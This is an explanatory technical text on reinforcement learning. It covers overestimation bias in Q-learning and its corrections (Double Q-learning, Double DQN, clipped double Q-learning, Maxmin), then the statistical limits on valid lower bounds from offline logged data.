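Estimates can pass this check and still be far too high. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt trained Q-learning on roulette, with 170 different one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away, which is worth 0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. A dollar on a single number can win $35, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the ceiling is $700, far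 above these estimates. The program keeps betting because walking away ends the task, so the estimate for that action stays at its correct value of 0, below the estimates for the bets.

Another warning sign is a value estimate that keeps rising while the policy's score falls. Disagreement between separately trained value functions also reveals error. If two estimates of the same value differ by 10, at least one is wrong by 5 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

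### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

Training software usually reports the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target. A small Bellman error can accompany a large value error, because errors add up along the path that the policy takes. Write the Bellman error as

$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')] - \hat Q(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* substitutes this equation into itself, once for each later step. The result is that the estimate equals the expected discounted sum of rewards minus Bellman errors, so

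$$\hat Q(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\delta(S_k,A_k)\Big]$$

If every estimate is 0.1 above its target and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimates are 10 too high. Adding 10 to every correct value also raises each target by 9.9, so the Bellman error is only 0.1, a hundredth of the overestimate.

The equation also implies that if no Bellman error is larger than $d$ in size, no value error is larger than $d/(1-\gamma)$. But this requires small Bellman errors at every state and action the policy might reach, and training measures them only on its own examples. The courier whose log never showed anyone charging a full battery had an average Bellman error of zero on all three logged actions, yet it predicted a return of 20 and earned nothing.

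Bellman errors on individual examples can also be large when the values are correct. With exact values for roulette, a winning bet on one number still gives an error of about 35, because the reward is so far from its average.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

In the ten-option example, the person uses the same averages to choose an option and to report its value. Van Hasselt's double estimator fixes this by splitting each option's trials into two sets of 50, A and B. The person picks the option with the highest average in set A and reports that option's average in set B. The luck that made the option look good in set A doesn't affect set B, so the reported value averages exactly 0 instead of 1.54.

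Van Hasselt proves what happens when the options differ. Let $\mu^A$ and $\mu^B$ be independent sets of estimates that are each correct on average, and let $a^*$ be the option with the highest estimate in A. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu^B(a^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(a^*)\big] \le \max_a Q(a)$$

The inequality is strict whenever the option chosen using set A has some chance of being inferior. The double estimator therefore tends to underestimate the best option's value, but its estimate of the chosen option's value is correct on average.

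Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0, and a person tries each 100 times, with results that have a standard deviation of 10. If they use all the trials both to choose an option and to estimate its value, they pick the better option 76 per cent of the time and report 1.20 on average, which is 0.44 more than the chosen options are worth. If they use half the trials to choose and the other half to estimate, they report 0.69 on average, which matches what the chosen options are worth. However, they pick the better option 69 per cent of the time, because only half the trials inform the choice.

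Double Q-learning applies this idea at every update. It keeps two tables and tosses a coin to decide which one to change. When it updates table A, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q_A(s',a)\big)$$

and the roles are reversed for table B. Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the optimal values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. The result about the sign of the bias covers only a single maximisation with independent, unbiased estimates. In Double Q-learning each table's targets include the other table's values, so their errors do not stay independent.

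Double Q-learning doubles the memory needed, and each experience updates only one of its two tables, although the program can use both to choose actions. In roulette, it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning, whose estimates were still between $9.58 and $9.64 even with a more favourable learning-rate schedule.

Van Hasselt's other experiment uses a small grid where each step earns −12 or +10 at random and reaching the goal earns 5. The best attainable value at the start is about 0.36. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, Double Q-learning earned clearly higher rewards than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting value was not much closer to 0.36. Higher rewards after a correction are therefore not enough to show that the value estimates have improved.

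### Double DQN and the Atari measurements

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network that takes screen images as input. It computes its targets with a second network, the target network, which is an older copy of the first. In the Atari experiments, the program refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the older copy as a stand-in for the second table. Their Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network, whose parameters are $\theta$, and values it with the older copy, whose parameters are $\theta^-$:

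$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

Double DQN needs no additional network and almost no extra computation, but its two sets of estimates are far from independent. They are identical immediately after each target-network refresh, when Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the error of a double estimate can be zero under the conditions of their theorem on fixed errors, but this doesn't determine the sign of Double DQN's bias.

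To measure the overestimate, they trained DQN and Double DQN on six games with six random seeds each. At regular points during training, they ran evaluation phases of 125,000 steps and averaged the highest estimated action value in each visited state. After training, they ran the best policy found and averaged the discounted returns from the states it visited. DQN's final estimates were consistently above these returns, in some games by a wide margin, while Double DQN's were much closer. Because the returns come from the best policy, the comparison understates the overestimate for the last policy in a training run if that policy was worse.

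Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated to some degree in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates climbed. Double DQN learned much more stably in both games. The researchers take this as evidence that overestimation, rather than some other instability of bootstrapping with networks, caused the scores to fall. However, DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its returns.

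The scores below are for 49 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player.

| Evaluation | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, up to 5 minutes: median | 93.5 | 114.7 | – |
| Usual start, up to 5 minutes: mean | 241.1 | 330.3 | – |
| Starts from human play, up to 30 minutes: median | 47.5 | 88.4 | 116.7 |
| Starts from human play, up to 30 minutes: mean | 122.0 | 273.1 | 475.2 |

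The averages hide large differences between games. With the usual start, Double DQN raised the score in Road Runner from 233 to 617 but lowered it in Centipede from 63 to 21. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games. The DQN figures come from earlier papers. Double DQN used settings chosen for DQN, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The tuned version updates the target network every 30,000 steps, explores less and changes the network's last layer, so its further gain isn't due to lower overestimation alone.

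### Actor-critic methods and the smaller of two critics

A robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, so a program can't list every action and take the one with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to output an action, and another, the critic, to estimate its value. The program repeatedly adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Each adjustment is a small step towards a maximum, though the program never computes one explicitly.

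*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* proves that these steps can cause overestimation too. Start from a policy $\pi$ and consider two small adjustments of the actor. One follows the critic's estimate and gives policy $\pi_c$, while the other follows the true value and gives policy $\pi_t$. Each adjustment is the better one by its own measure:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,\pi_c(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,\pi_t(s))]$$

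$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\pi(s,\pi_t(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q_\pi(s,\pi_c(s))]$$

Suppose that, on average, the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_t$'s actions. Then its estimate for $\pi_c$ is at least its estimate for $\pi_t$, which is at least the true value for $\pi_t$, which is at least the true value for $\pi_c$. The critic therefore does not underestimate the actions the program will take, and will usually overestimate them.

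The proof assumes a deterministic actor, sufficiently small steps and gradients scaled to the same length. Without the scaling, it needs somewhat stricter conditions. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the critic isn't already too low. Even without that assumption, adding the two inequalities shows that the critic's average error is at least as high for $\pi_c$, which follows the critic, as for $\pi_t$, which follows the true values, but not how large the difference is. In experiments on two simulated walking robots, DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, clearly overestimated its returns.

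Copying Double DQN's remedy didn't help, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and older networks give nearly the same estimates. Training two separate actors and critics, as in the original Double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation without eliminating it. The critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's targets, so they shared errors. The solution, clipped double Q-learning, values the next action with whichever critic gives the lower estimate:

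$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

This target is never higher than the target from either critic alone, but it can still be too high, since both critics may overestimate the same action. It can also be too low. If the two errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate for a fixed action averages $0.56\sigma$ below the true value. The paper defends this bias by arguing that underestimates spread less than overestimates because the actor avoids actions with low estimates. The minimum also favours states where the critics' errors vary little, which the paper regards as safer.

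The resulting algorithm, TD3, makes two other changes. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and it adds a little noise to the next action so that similar actions get similar values. An experiment with one of the robots suggests why the timing of actor updates matters. With a fixed policy, the value estimates settled at similar levels however quickly the target network followed the current one. But when the actor was also learning, a fast-changing target network made the estimates diverge.

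Average returns from ten trials of a million steps each show how much the choice of target matters:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Single critic's target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two actors and two critics | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's target | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

For Ant, a four-legged robot, taking the lower estimate gives almost five times the return of a single critic. For HalfCheetah, it slightly reduces the return, and the best result comes from a version that barely reduces the overestimation.

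### Taking the smallest of many estimates

Maxmin Q-learning extends the minimum to $N$ tables or networks. It finds the lowest estimate for each action and then takes the highest of these:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a')$$

The maximum pushes the result up and the minimum pushes it down, so the choice of $N$ controls the bias. *Maxmin Q-learning* calculates the balance for a state with $M$ equally good actions and independent errors spread uniformly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The average bias of the target is

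$$\gamma\tau\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k + 1/N}$$

With one table this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. As $N$ grows, the bias falls towards $-\gamma\tau$. In units of $\gamma\tau$, it comes to:

| Number of tables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally good actions | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Two equally good actions | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.67 |

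Four tables remove the average bias almost exactly in states with ten good actions, but produce a substantial underestimate in states with two. Most tasks contain both kinds of state, so no single $N$ is right for every state. The formula also assumes that actions have equal true values, which is rarely the case in real states.

If the program divides the same examples evenly among $N$ tables, each gets less data, so $\tau$ grows with the square root of $N$, and every bias in the table grows with it. *Maxmin Q-learning* calculates that the minimum then varies less than a single table's estimate only if there are at least eight tables. By the same formulas, eight tables remove the bias only when a state has about 160 equally good actions, so in most problems a designer can't get both zero bias and lower variance. Like Q-learning, the table-based version converges to the optimal values.

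In the experiments, using more estimates sometimes slowed early learning but improved the final result. One test was Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. When noise with a standard deviation of 50 was added to the reward at every step, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps and Double Q-learning took over 400 steps in some runs, while Maxmin Q-learning remained much more stable. Its neural-network version matched or outperformed the alternatives on seven benchmark tasks, with the number of networks chosen for each task from a range of two to nine.

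Other ensembles average their estimates, which reduces the noise and with it the overestimation, but some overestimation remains when the number of estimates is finite. Chen and colleagues' randomised method keeps a larger set of critics and takes the lowest estimate from a small random subset for each target, so adding critics doesn't necessarily lower the target.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

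Döring and colleagues argue that the correction should differ between actions because uneven overestimation does the most damage. Their method, ADDQ, estimates the whole distribution of possible returns and uses a weighted average of the Q-learning and Double Q-learning targets. Q-learning's target gets a weight of 0.75 if the variance of an action's returns is less than 0.75 times the average for that state, 0.25 if it is more than 1.25 times the average, and 0.5 otherwise.

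The table-based version provably converges, and on a small grid its bias was much smaller than either parent method's. In ten Atari games with ten seeds each, the method never failed completely, whereas Q-learning and Double Q-learning each did on some games. On five simulated robots, it did better than both but much worse than taking the lower of two critics' estimates.

The spread of returns is an imperfect measure of the size of the bias. In Döring and colleagues' model problem, the overestimation shrinks as the program tries an action more times, but the expected spread stays the same. ADDQ can therefore keep applying a strong correction to an action whose value is already estimated accurately.

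Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested how existing corrections cope with many actions. Their problem has one state and up to 80 actions, all with an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so every true value is 0. The discount factor is 0.95. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the highest value estimates at the end of training were:

| Method | 20 actions | 40 actions | 80 actions |
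|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 24.6 | 32.8 | 39.6 |
| Average of two tables | 17.4 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Maxmin Q-learning, two tables | 4.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −40.2 | −53.5 |

Maxmin Q-learning's result fits the theory, since two tables are too few to offset a maximum over so many actions. Double Q-learning's negative average is more surprising, because van Hasselt's result implies zero bias when all options are equally good. Li, Tan and colleagues explain it by noting that one table may give an unusually low value to an action that the other selected. But independent errors would be too high as often as too low, so this can't account for a negative average by itself. The cause may be that the tables learn from each other or that they jointly decide which actions to try, both of which depart from van Hasselt's assumptions.

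Their own method uses one table to shortlist the $K$ actions with the highest values, then takes the other table's highest value within that shortlist. With $K = 1$ this is Double Q-learning, and a longer shortlist raises the estimate. In a test where the true value was 0, the estimate for 40 actions was −2.4 with a shortlist of four and 3.9 with a shortlist of five. For 80 actions, it was −14.9 with a shortlist of four and −0.6 with a shortlist of six. The researchers could identify the best $K$ because they knew the true value. In a real task, someone would first have to run the policy to measure the overestimate. In their tests with neural networks, the method's average return in a simplified version of Asterix was at least 53 per cent higher than any competing method's.

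### Whether removing the bias helps learning

The mixed results on individual games and robots suggest that removing the bias may not always help a learner. In the noisy-region experiment from *Maxmin Q-learning*, the effect depended on whether the region was worth entering. Rewards in the region varied by up to 1 either side of their average, and changing that average from 0.1 to −0.1 reversed the ranking of the methods. When the average was 0.1, Double Q-learning was slower than Q-learning and underestimated the region so much that it settled on a worse policy.

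Underestimation can also leave a learner stuck. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.99. In the initial state, the learner can stay, which earns 1.1, or leave, which earns 1 immediately and at every later step. Staying forever is worth 110, and leaving is worth 100.

Suppose the program currently values the initial state at 100.16. Staying for another step then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, which is only 0.26 more than leaving. If every estimate has a fresh random error of up to 1 in either direction, the program picks the wrong action 38 per cent of the time. The double estimator correctly reports the average value of these choices:

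$$0.622 \times 100.26 + 0.378 \times 100 = 100.16$$

This is the value the program started with, so on average the updates leave it unchanged. If the value had started at 110, staying would have looked better by 10, and errors of this size could never have reversed the choice. In a simulation with normally distributed errors, almost a third of 1,000 runs had not found the best policy after 200,000 updates.

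Ren and colleagues prove that every such resting point of Double Q-learning equals the true value of the policy that results from choosing actions with these errors. Comparing predictions with returns would therefore show no overestimate, even though the policy earns almost 10 less than the best one. They also find several resting points for clipped double Q-learning in a slightly different problem.

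Ordinary Q-learning does no better in the original example. Under the same errors, taking the higher of two noisy estimates at every step raises the second state's value from 100 to 133, so here too leaving looks almost as good as staying. At the only fixed point, the initial state's value is about 133.5 and the program stays just 60 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning can have several fixed points in other problems.

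One proposed remedy uses a second estimate as a floor under the target. This estimate comes from a simplified model of the task, which merges similar states and computes their values in a table. In the two-state example, a floor of 100.5 was enough to get the program unstuck. The remedy improved Double Q-learning and its clipped variant on a range of Atari games. If the floor is itself too high, however, overestimation returns.

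According to both papers, changing the bias from positive to negative does not always improve learning. Neither shows that an inflated prediction is safe to rely on.

### Why a small average bias is not a bound

An average bias of zero can combine overestimates in some states with underestimates in others. For example, suppose Maxmin Q-learning uses three tables in a task where 60 per cent of states have ten equally good actions and the rest have two. From the table of biases above, the targets are on average 0.19 too high in the first group and 0.29 too low in the second, in units of $\gamma\tau$. The average bias across all states is then almost zero, even though the targets are too high on average in most states.

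Removing the bias at one particular state isn't enough either. With ten equally good actions and four tables, the average bias is close to zero. For any one action, all four tables are too high with probability 1/16, assuming independent errors that are as likely to be positive as negative. The result exceeds the true value if this happens for at least one of the ten actions, which has a probability of

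$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{16}\Big)^{10} = 0.48$$

As a lower bound, this almost unbiased estimate would therefore fail about half the time.

Using more tables reduces the failure rate but increases the average underestimate. With nine tables, the failure rate falls to 1.9 per cent, below the 2.5 per cent of an ordinary one-sided bound. But this depends entirely on the tables' errors being independent. Networks that learn from the same experience, with targets computed from each other's estimates, share many of their mistakes. If all nine tables have identical errors, taking the minimum changes nothing, and the highest estimate exceeds the true value in 1,023 out of 1,024 repetitions.

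## Checking whether the data can support a bound

Suppose a log contains thousands of records of action A and none of action B. Consider two worlds that are identical except that B always gives a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. This log is equally likely in both worlds, so a lower bound on B's value computed from the log alone can't depend on which world produced it.

Let $L(D)$ be the lower bound computed from a log $D$. For a 95 per cent bound to be valid when B's reward is 0, $L(D)$ must be 0 or less for at least 95 per cent of logs. The same logs are equally likely when B's reward is 1, so the bound is also 0 or less at least 95 per cent of the time in that case. It is valid in both cases but uninformative, and more records of A or a better algorithm wouldn't raise it.

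An action can also be missing from a log by chance. If the behaviour policy, which chose the logged actions, takes action B on average once in 1,000 steps, about 37 per cent of logs with 1,000 records contain no example of B.

Only knowledge from outside the data can tell the two worlds apart. For example, anyone who understands batteries knows what charging a full one does, even though the delivery firm has no record of it. A neural network's predictions for unrecorded actions can't replace this knowledge, because they depend on the network's architecture and training and may be wrong.

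### Measuring coverage

Coverage compares what a policy would do with what the log contains. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of log records with that state and action. The concentrability ratio is the largest quotient of the two:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Suppose the firm has logged 250 runs of four shifts, each starting with a charged battery, for 1,000 records in all. The discount factor is 0.5, as before.

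| State and action | Share of log | Never charge | Charge when low | Always charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, deliver | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Low, deliver | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, charge | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Charged, charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Largest ratio | | 1.7 | 6.7 | infinite |

The log covers well the policy of never charging. The best policy, charging when low, has a ratio four times as high because the log has only 50 records of charging.

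The ratio limits how much worse an estimate can be for the policy than for the log. If the mean squared Bellman error over the log is $\epsilon^2$, the mean over the policy's own steps is at most $C_\pi\epsilon^2$. Since a value error is a discounted sum of Bellman errors, the error in the policy's starting value is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi\,\epsilon^2}}{1-\gamma}$$

For a ratio of 6.7 and a mean squared error of 0.01, this gives 0.52. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 26.

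Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter condition, which limits the ratio for every policy at every time step. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that this is demanding in the board game Go, where almost every position is reachable by some policy. Even if a log were spread evenly over all positions, the ratio would grow with the number of positions. A bound for one policy requires the data to cover only that policy.

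### Realisability and completeness

Programs that represent values with a network or formula, rather than a table, search within a limited class of functions. Realisability means the class contains the true value function. Completeness means it also contains every training target that the Bellman update produces from its members.

Adding functions to a class can make it incomplete, although it can't make it unrealisable. The policy of never charging has true values of 15 for a charged battery and 6 for a low one. A class containing only the pair (15, 6) is realisable, and it is complete because the Bellman update returns the same pair. If we add the pair (17, 10), the class is still realisable but no longer complete. Updating the new pair gives 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 17 and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and the class doesn't contain (17, 8). Adding (17, 8) would require adding (16, 7), then (15.5, 6.5), and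 so on without end.

Completeness matters because the randomness of sampled targets hides the Bellman errors in a log. A common remedy is to find the function in the class that best predicts the targets and subtract its squared error from the estimate's. If the class is complete, the difference is the squared Bellman error, apart from sampling noise.

Without completeness, the subtraction can hide real errors. In the two-member class, the best prediction of the targets of (17, 10) is (17, 10) itself. Its apparent Bellman error is therefore zero, and it passes the test however large the log grows, even though it overestimates the value of a low battery by 4. The true pair also passes, so a program that reports the lowest value among the functions that pass still has a valid bound. But a false pair such as (13, 2) would pass in the same way, and would keep the bound for a charged battery at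 13 however much data was added. For this method, validity depends on realisability, and completeness makes the bound tighter. A method that reports a single fitted function with a margin for sampling error may also need completeness for validity.

### Wide bounds and wrong bounds

With a table of values, poor coverage loosens a bound but doesn't invalidate it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the records for one table entry are independent and average 0.6. A standard 95 per cent lower bound on the true average subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of records. That gives 0.55 for 500 records, 0.43 for 50 and 0.05 for 5. With no records, the bound is 0.

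A misspecified model can instead produce a narrow bound around the wrong number. Suppose the firm has logged 200 trips at each whole distance from one to five kilometres. They earn one point per kilometre on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The firm fits a straight line and computes a 97.5 per cent lower bound of about 9.4 on the average earnings from a ten-kilometre trip. But the battery runs out after six kilometres, and ten-kilometre trips actually earn an average of 2.

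The bound almost always fails, and nothing in the log shows this because the line fits every recorded distance. Four times as many trips would raise the bound to 9.7, even further from the true value. A table with a separate entry for each distance would have given a bound of 0 for ten kilometres, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

Using a guessed concentrability ratio in a formula carries the same danger. If the true ratio is 60 and the analyst enters 6, the margin is too small by a factor of about three, and the poor coverage makes the bound invalid.

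### How errors multiply over many steps

Even when the model is right, the log may need to be impractically large. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study tasks with $H$ steps and $d$ known features for each state and action in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that every policy's value function is exactly a weighted sum of the features, and that the log covers all feature directions as evenly as possible. For a one-step task, ordinary regression is then accurate with a moderate amount of data. For $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues prove that estimating a policy's value to within a constant error with 90 per cent probability can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

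For example, with eight features and ten steps, their construction has four ordinary states and one hub at each step. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next step's hub and the other to the next ordinary state in the same column. A hub always leads to the next hub. The features make each hub worth twice as much as moving from an ordinary state at the same step to the next hub, so the hub's value doubles with each step back from the end.

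The policy starts at a hub, but the log contains only ordinary states. In their final step these pay 1 or −1 at random:

- In one world the average payment is 0, so the policy is worth 0.
- In the other it is 1/1,024, and ten doublings make the policy worth 1.

The logs differ only in how often the final payment is positive, which is 50 per cent of the time in one and 50.05 per cent in the other. Telling them apart takes on the order of a million records, or a trillion with 20 steps. Unlike in the example with action B, enough records will eventually distinguish the two cases. Regression gives an unbiased estimate, but it multiplies the error in the final payment by 1,024.

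Wang and colleagues describe two ways to restore a guarantee. The first requires the log to resemble very closely what the policy would encounter, because their error bound multiplies the mismatch factors from every step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 grows to 117 and a factor of 2 to more than a thousand trillion. The second requires completeness for the policy under study. If the log also covers all feature directions, the required number of records is polynomial in the number of steps and features.

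### Misleading records

A limit on the concentrability ratio is a stronger condition than feature coverage, but Foster and colleagues prove that it doesn't solve the problem either. They assume a ratio of at most 16 for every policy and a class of two functions, one of which is the true value function of every policy. Even then, the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

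In this construction, the learner chooses between a safe action of known value and a gamble. The gamble leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, each of which may lead to a prize.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a state in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the prize from a random intermediate state | 1/8 | 1/8 |

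The gamble is worth twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, and the safe action's value is halfway between the two. But the log samples all the intermediate states evenly, including those outside the group, which no policy can reach. The prize therefore appears equally often in both worlds. States outside the group lead to a different ending, which also appears equally often in both worlds, and the log omits the reward there. Only repeated records of the same intermediate state could reveal the grouping, and these are rare when there are many states. Che compares such misleading data to a cleaning robot's log that includes records of the robot on a shelf it could never reach by itself.

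With a billion states, the proof rules out success only for logs of up to 50 records. It matters because it shows that no formula based solely on the ratio, the discount factor and the size of the class can give a sufficient number of records. The same limit applies to estimating the value of one fixed policy.

A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers logs whose records come from states that real policies visit. For these logs, the required number of records grows with the number of states, or exponentially with either the ratio or $1/(1-\gamma)$. Completeness restores a guarantee in both settings. So does a stronger form of coverage, in which the log gives enough weight to every state that any action could lead to, even from states that no policy reaches. Deterministic transitions also suffice.

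These results concern separate records of single steps. Che reports a positive result by Tkachuk and colleagues for complete runs, which contain more information. It requires that every policy's value be linear in the features and that the log cover every policy. The required number of runs grows as $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss. With a ratio $C$ of 2, ten steps ($H$), eight features ($d$) and an acceptable loss of 1, this is about 650 billion, compared with a million records in the exponential example. Both figures leave out constants, so they don't predict how much data would be needed, but even a polynomial guarantee can require more data than is practical to collect.

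Complete runs don't help if the other conditions are weaker. Che, Jia and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* for a log that covers only one policy and a function class that need only contain that policy's value function.

### Accurate values and poor choices

Completeness isn't enough to learn a good policy when the log covers only the optimal policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) assumes a complete class of four functions that includes the optimal value function, and a log with a small concentrability ratio for the optimal policy.

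In their example, the learner first chooses between two actions. One pays 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 slightly more often, with probability $1/2 + \Delta$. Each then leads through one of many intermediate states to a final choice:

- After the slightly better action, the final action in the log pays 1.
- After the other, the final action in the log pays 0. Two unrecorded actions pay 1 and −2, and the learner doesn't know which is which.

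The optimal values of the two opening actions differ by only $\Delta$, because an agent that knew the rewards could earn 1 at the end of either route. A learner that avoids unrecorded actions earns 1 on one route and 0 on the other. It may know the optimal values almost exactly and still not know which opening action is safe, in which case it loses about 0.5 on average by guessing, however small $\Delta$ is.

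The learner could compare the opening payments, but with $\Delta = 0.01$ that takes on the order of 10,000 records. It could also look for an intermediate state that appears both in a record of an opening action and in a record of what follows, but with 100 million states that also takes on the order of 10,000 records. Even learners that have complete runs fail on a more elaborate version of the example.

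The result concerns finding a policy almost as good as the best one, so it doesn't rule out a valid lower bound for some other policy. The behaviour policy in the example picks the opening actions equally often and then takes the recorded final action, so its average return is easy to estimate.

Liu and colleagues identify three kinds of extra structure that limit the loss from choosing the wrong action. The best action may be better than the next best by a clear margin in every state. With continuous actions, the value may fall at a known minimum rate as the action moves away from the best one. Or the designer may penalise departures from a reference policy, in which case the guarantee applies to the reward minus the penalty. Each also needs a condition that makes the values possible to estimate, such as completeness.

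The table below shows these results alongside others that Che lists. "Enough" means the required log grows polynomially with the stated quantities but not with the number of states.

| The class contains | The log covers | Type of record | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's value function | All feature directions | Single steps | No |
| Every policy's value function | Every policy | Single steps | No |
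| Every policy's value function, all linear | Every policy | Complete runs | Yes |
| Every Bellman target | Every policy | Single steps | Yes |
| One policy's value function | That policy | Complete runs | No |
| Optimal value function and every Bellman target | The best policy | Either | No |
| Every Bellman target, with linear values and linear, deterministic rewards | One policy | Single steps | Yes, for matching that policy |
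| Every policy's value function | One policy | Complete runs | Unknown in 2025 |

### Hidden causes of logged actions

All these results assume that an action's logged outcomes are typical of what it would produce under a new policy. Suppose delivering on a low battery earns 5 points on calm days and 1 on windy days, and half of all days are calm. The average is 3, as before. Suppose also that couriers with a low battery deliver on 90 per cent of calm days but only 10 per cent of windy ones, and the log doesn't record the wind. The average logged reward for low-battery deliveries is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6.

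With 10,000 of these deliveries, a 97.5 per cent lower bound is about 4.58, but always delivering would earn 3. The wind is a hidden confounder, meaning that it affects both the action and the outcome but isn't recorded in the log.

The problem can't be detected from the log, for the same reason B's value couldn't be. If couriers instead tossed a coin to decide, and any delivery earned 5 points with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, the log would look the same, but the true average would be 4.6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the missing condition sequential exchangeability. Roughly, the recorded history must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its later results.

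Choosing the action by coin toss on some shifts would meet the condition for those shifts. Without randomisation, we can still calculate a worst case. Couriers delivered on half of their low-battery shifts and earned an average of 4.6. Delivering on the other half would have earned at least 0, so the average from delivering on every low-battery shift is at least 2.3, less a margin for sampling error. This bound holds whatever the hidden cause, but the worst cases add up over many steps, and the bound may become too loose to be useful.

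### Changing conditions and rare losses

A bound describes the environment that produced the log. Suppose each average reward may since have changed by up to $b$, and that each action now leads somewhere different with probability up to $\eta$. If values span a range of $W$, the policy's value can have fallen by as much as

$$\frac{b + \gamma\eta W}{1-\gamma}$$

If values range from 0 to 100, the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are unchanged, the value may have dropped by 9.9 when one transition in a thousand now leads to a different state. The new policy can itself cause such changes, for example if customers order differently once deliveries become faster.

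Rare, large losses cause a different failure. Suppose a step usually pays 1 but loses 2,000 once in a thousand times, for an average of about −1. In about 61 per cent of logs with 500 independent steps, no loss appears and every reward is 1. The usual lower bound, the average minus 1.96 standard errors, is then 1. The bound therefore exceeds the true average at least that often, although its nominal failure rate is 2.5 per cent.

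Someone who knows the full range of rewards can use the formula based on that range. Its margin at 95 per cent confidence is 110, so the bound is valid but of little use. Heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values are too frequent for normal approximations, may have no known range. Capping large gains is safe because it can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average capped reward also holds for the original average. Capping large losses would raise the average and could make the bound false.

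### What the data can test

Logged data can sometimes show that a condition fails, but can rarely prove that one holds. For linear models, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the features are inadequate. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the held-out records come from the same states and actions as the training data. For example, the line through the one- to five-kilometre trips would predict held-out trips of those lengths well.

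Steier also recommends a coverage check before deployment, using estimated concentrability ratios or a measure of how unusual an action's features are compared with those in the log. If coverage is poor, the operator should hold back the new policy and gather more data. The estimated ratios need careful interpretation because they are unreliable for states that the log barely contains.

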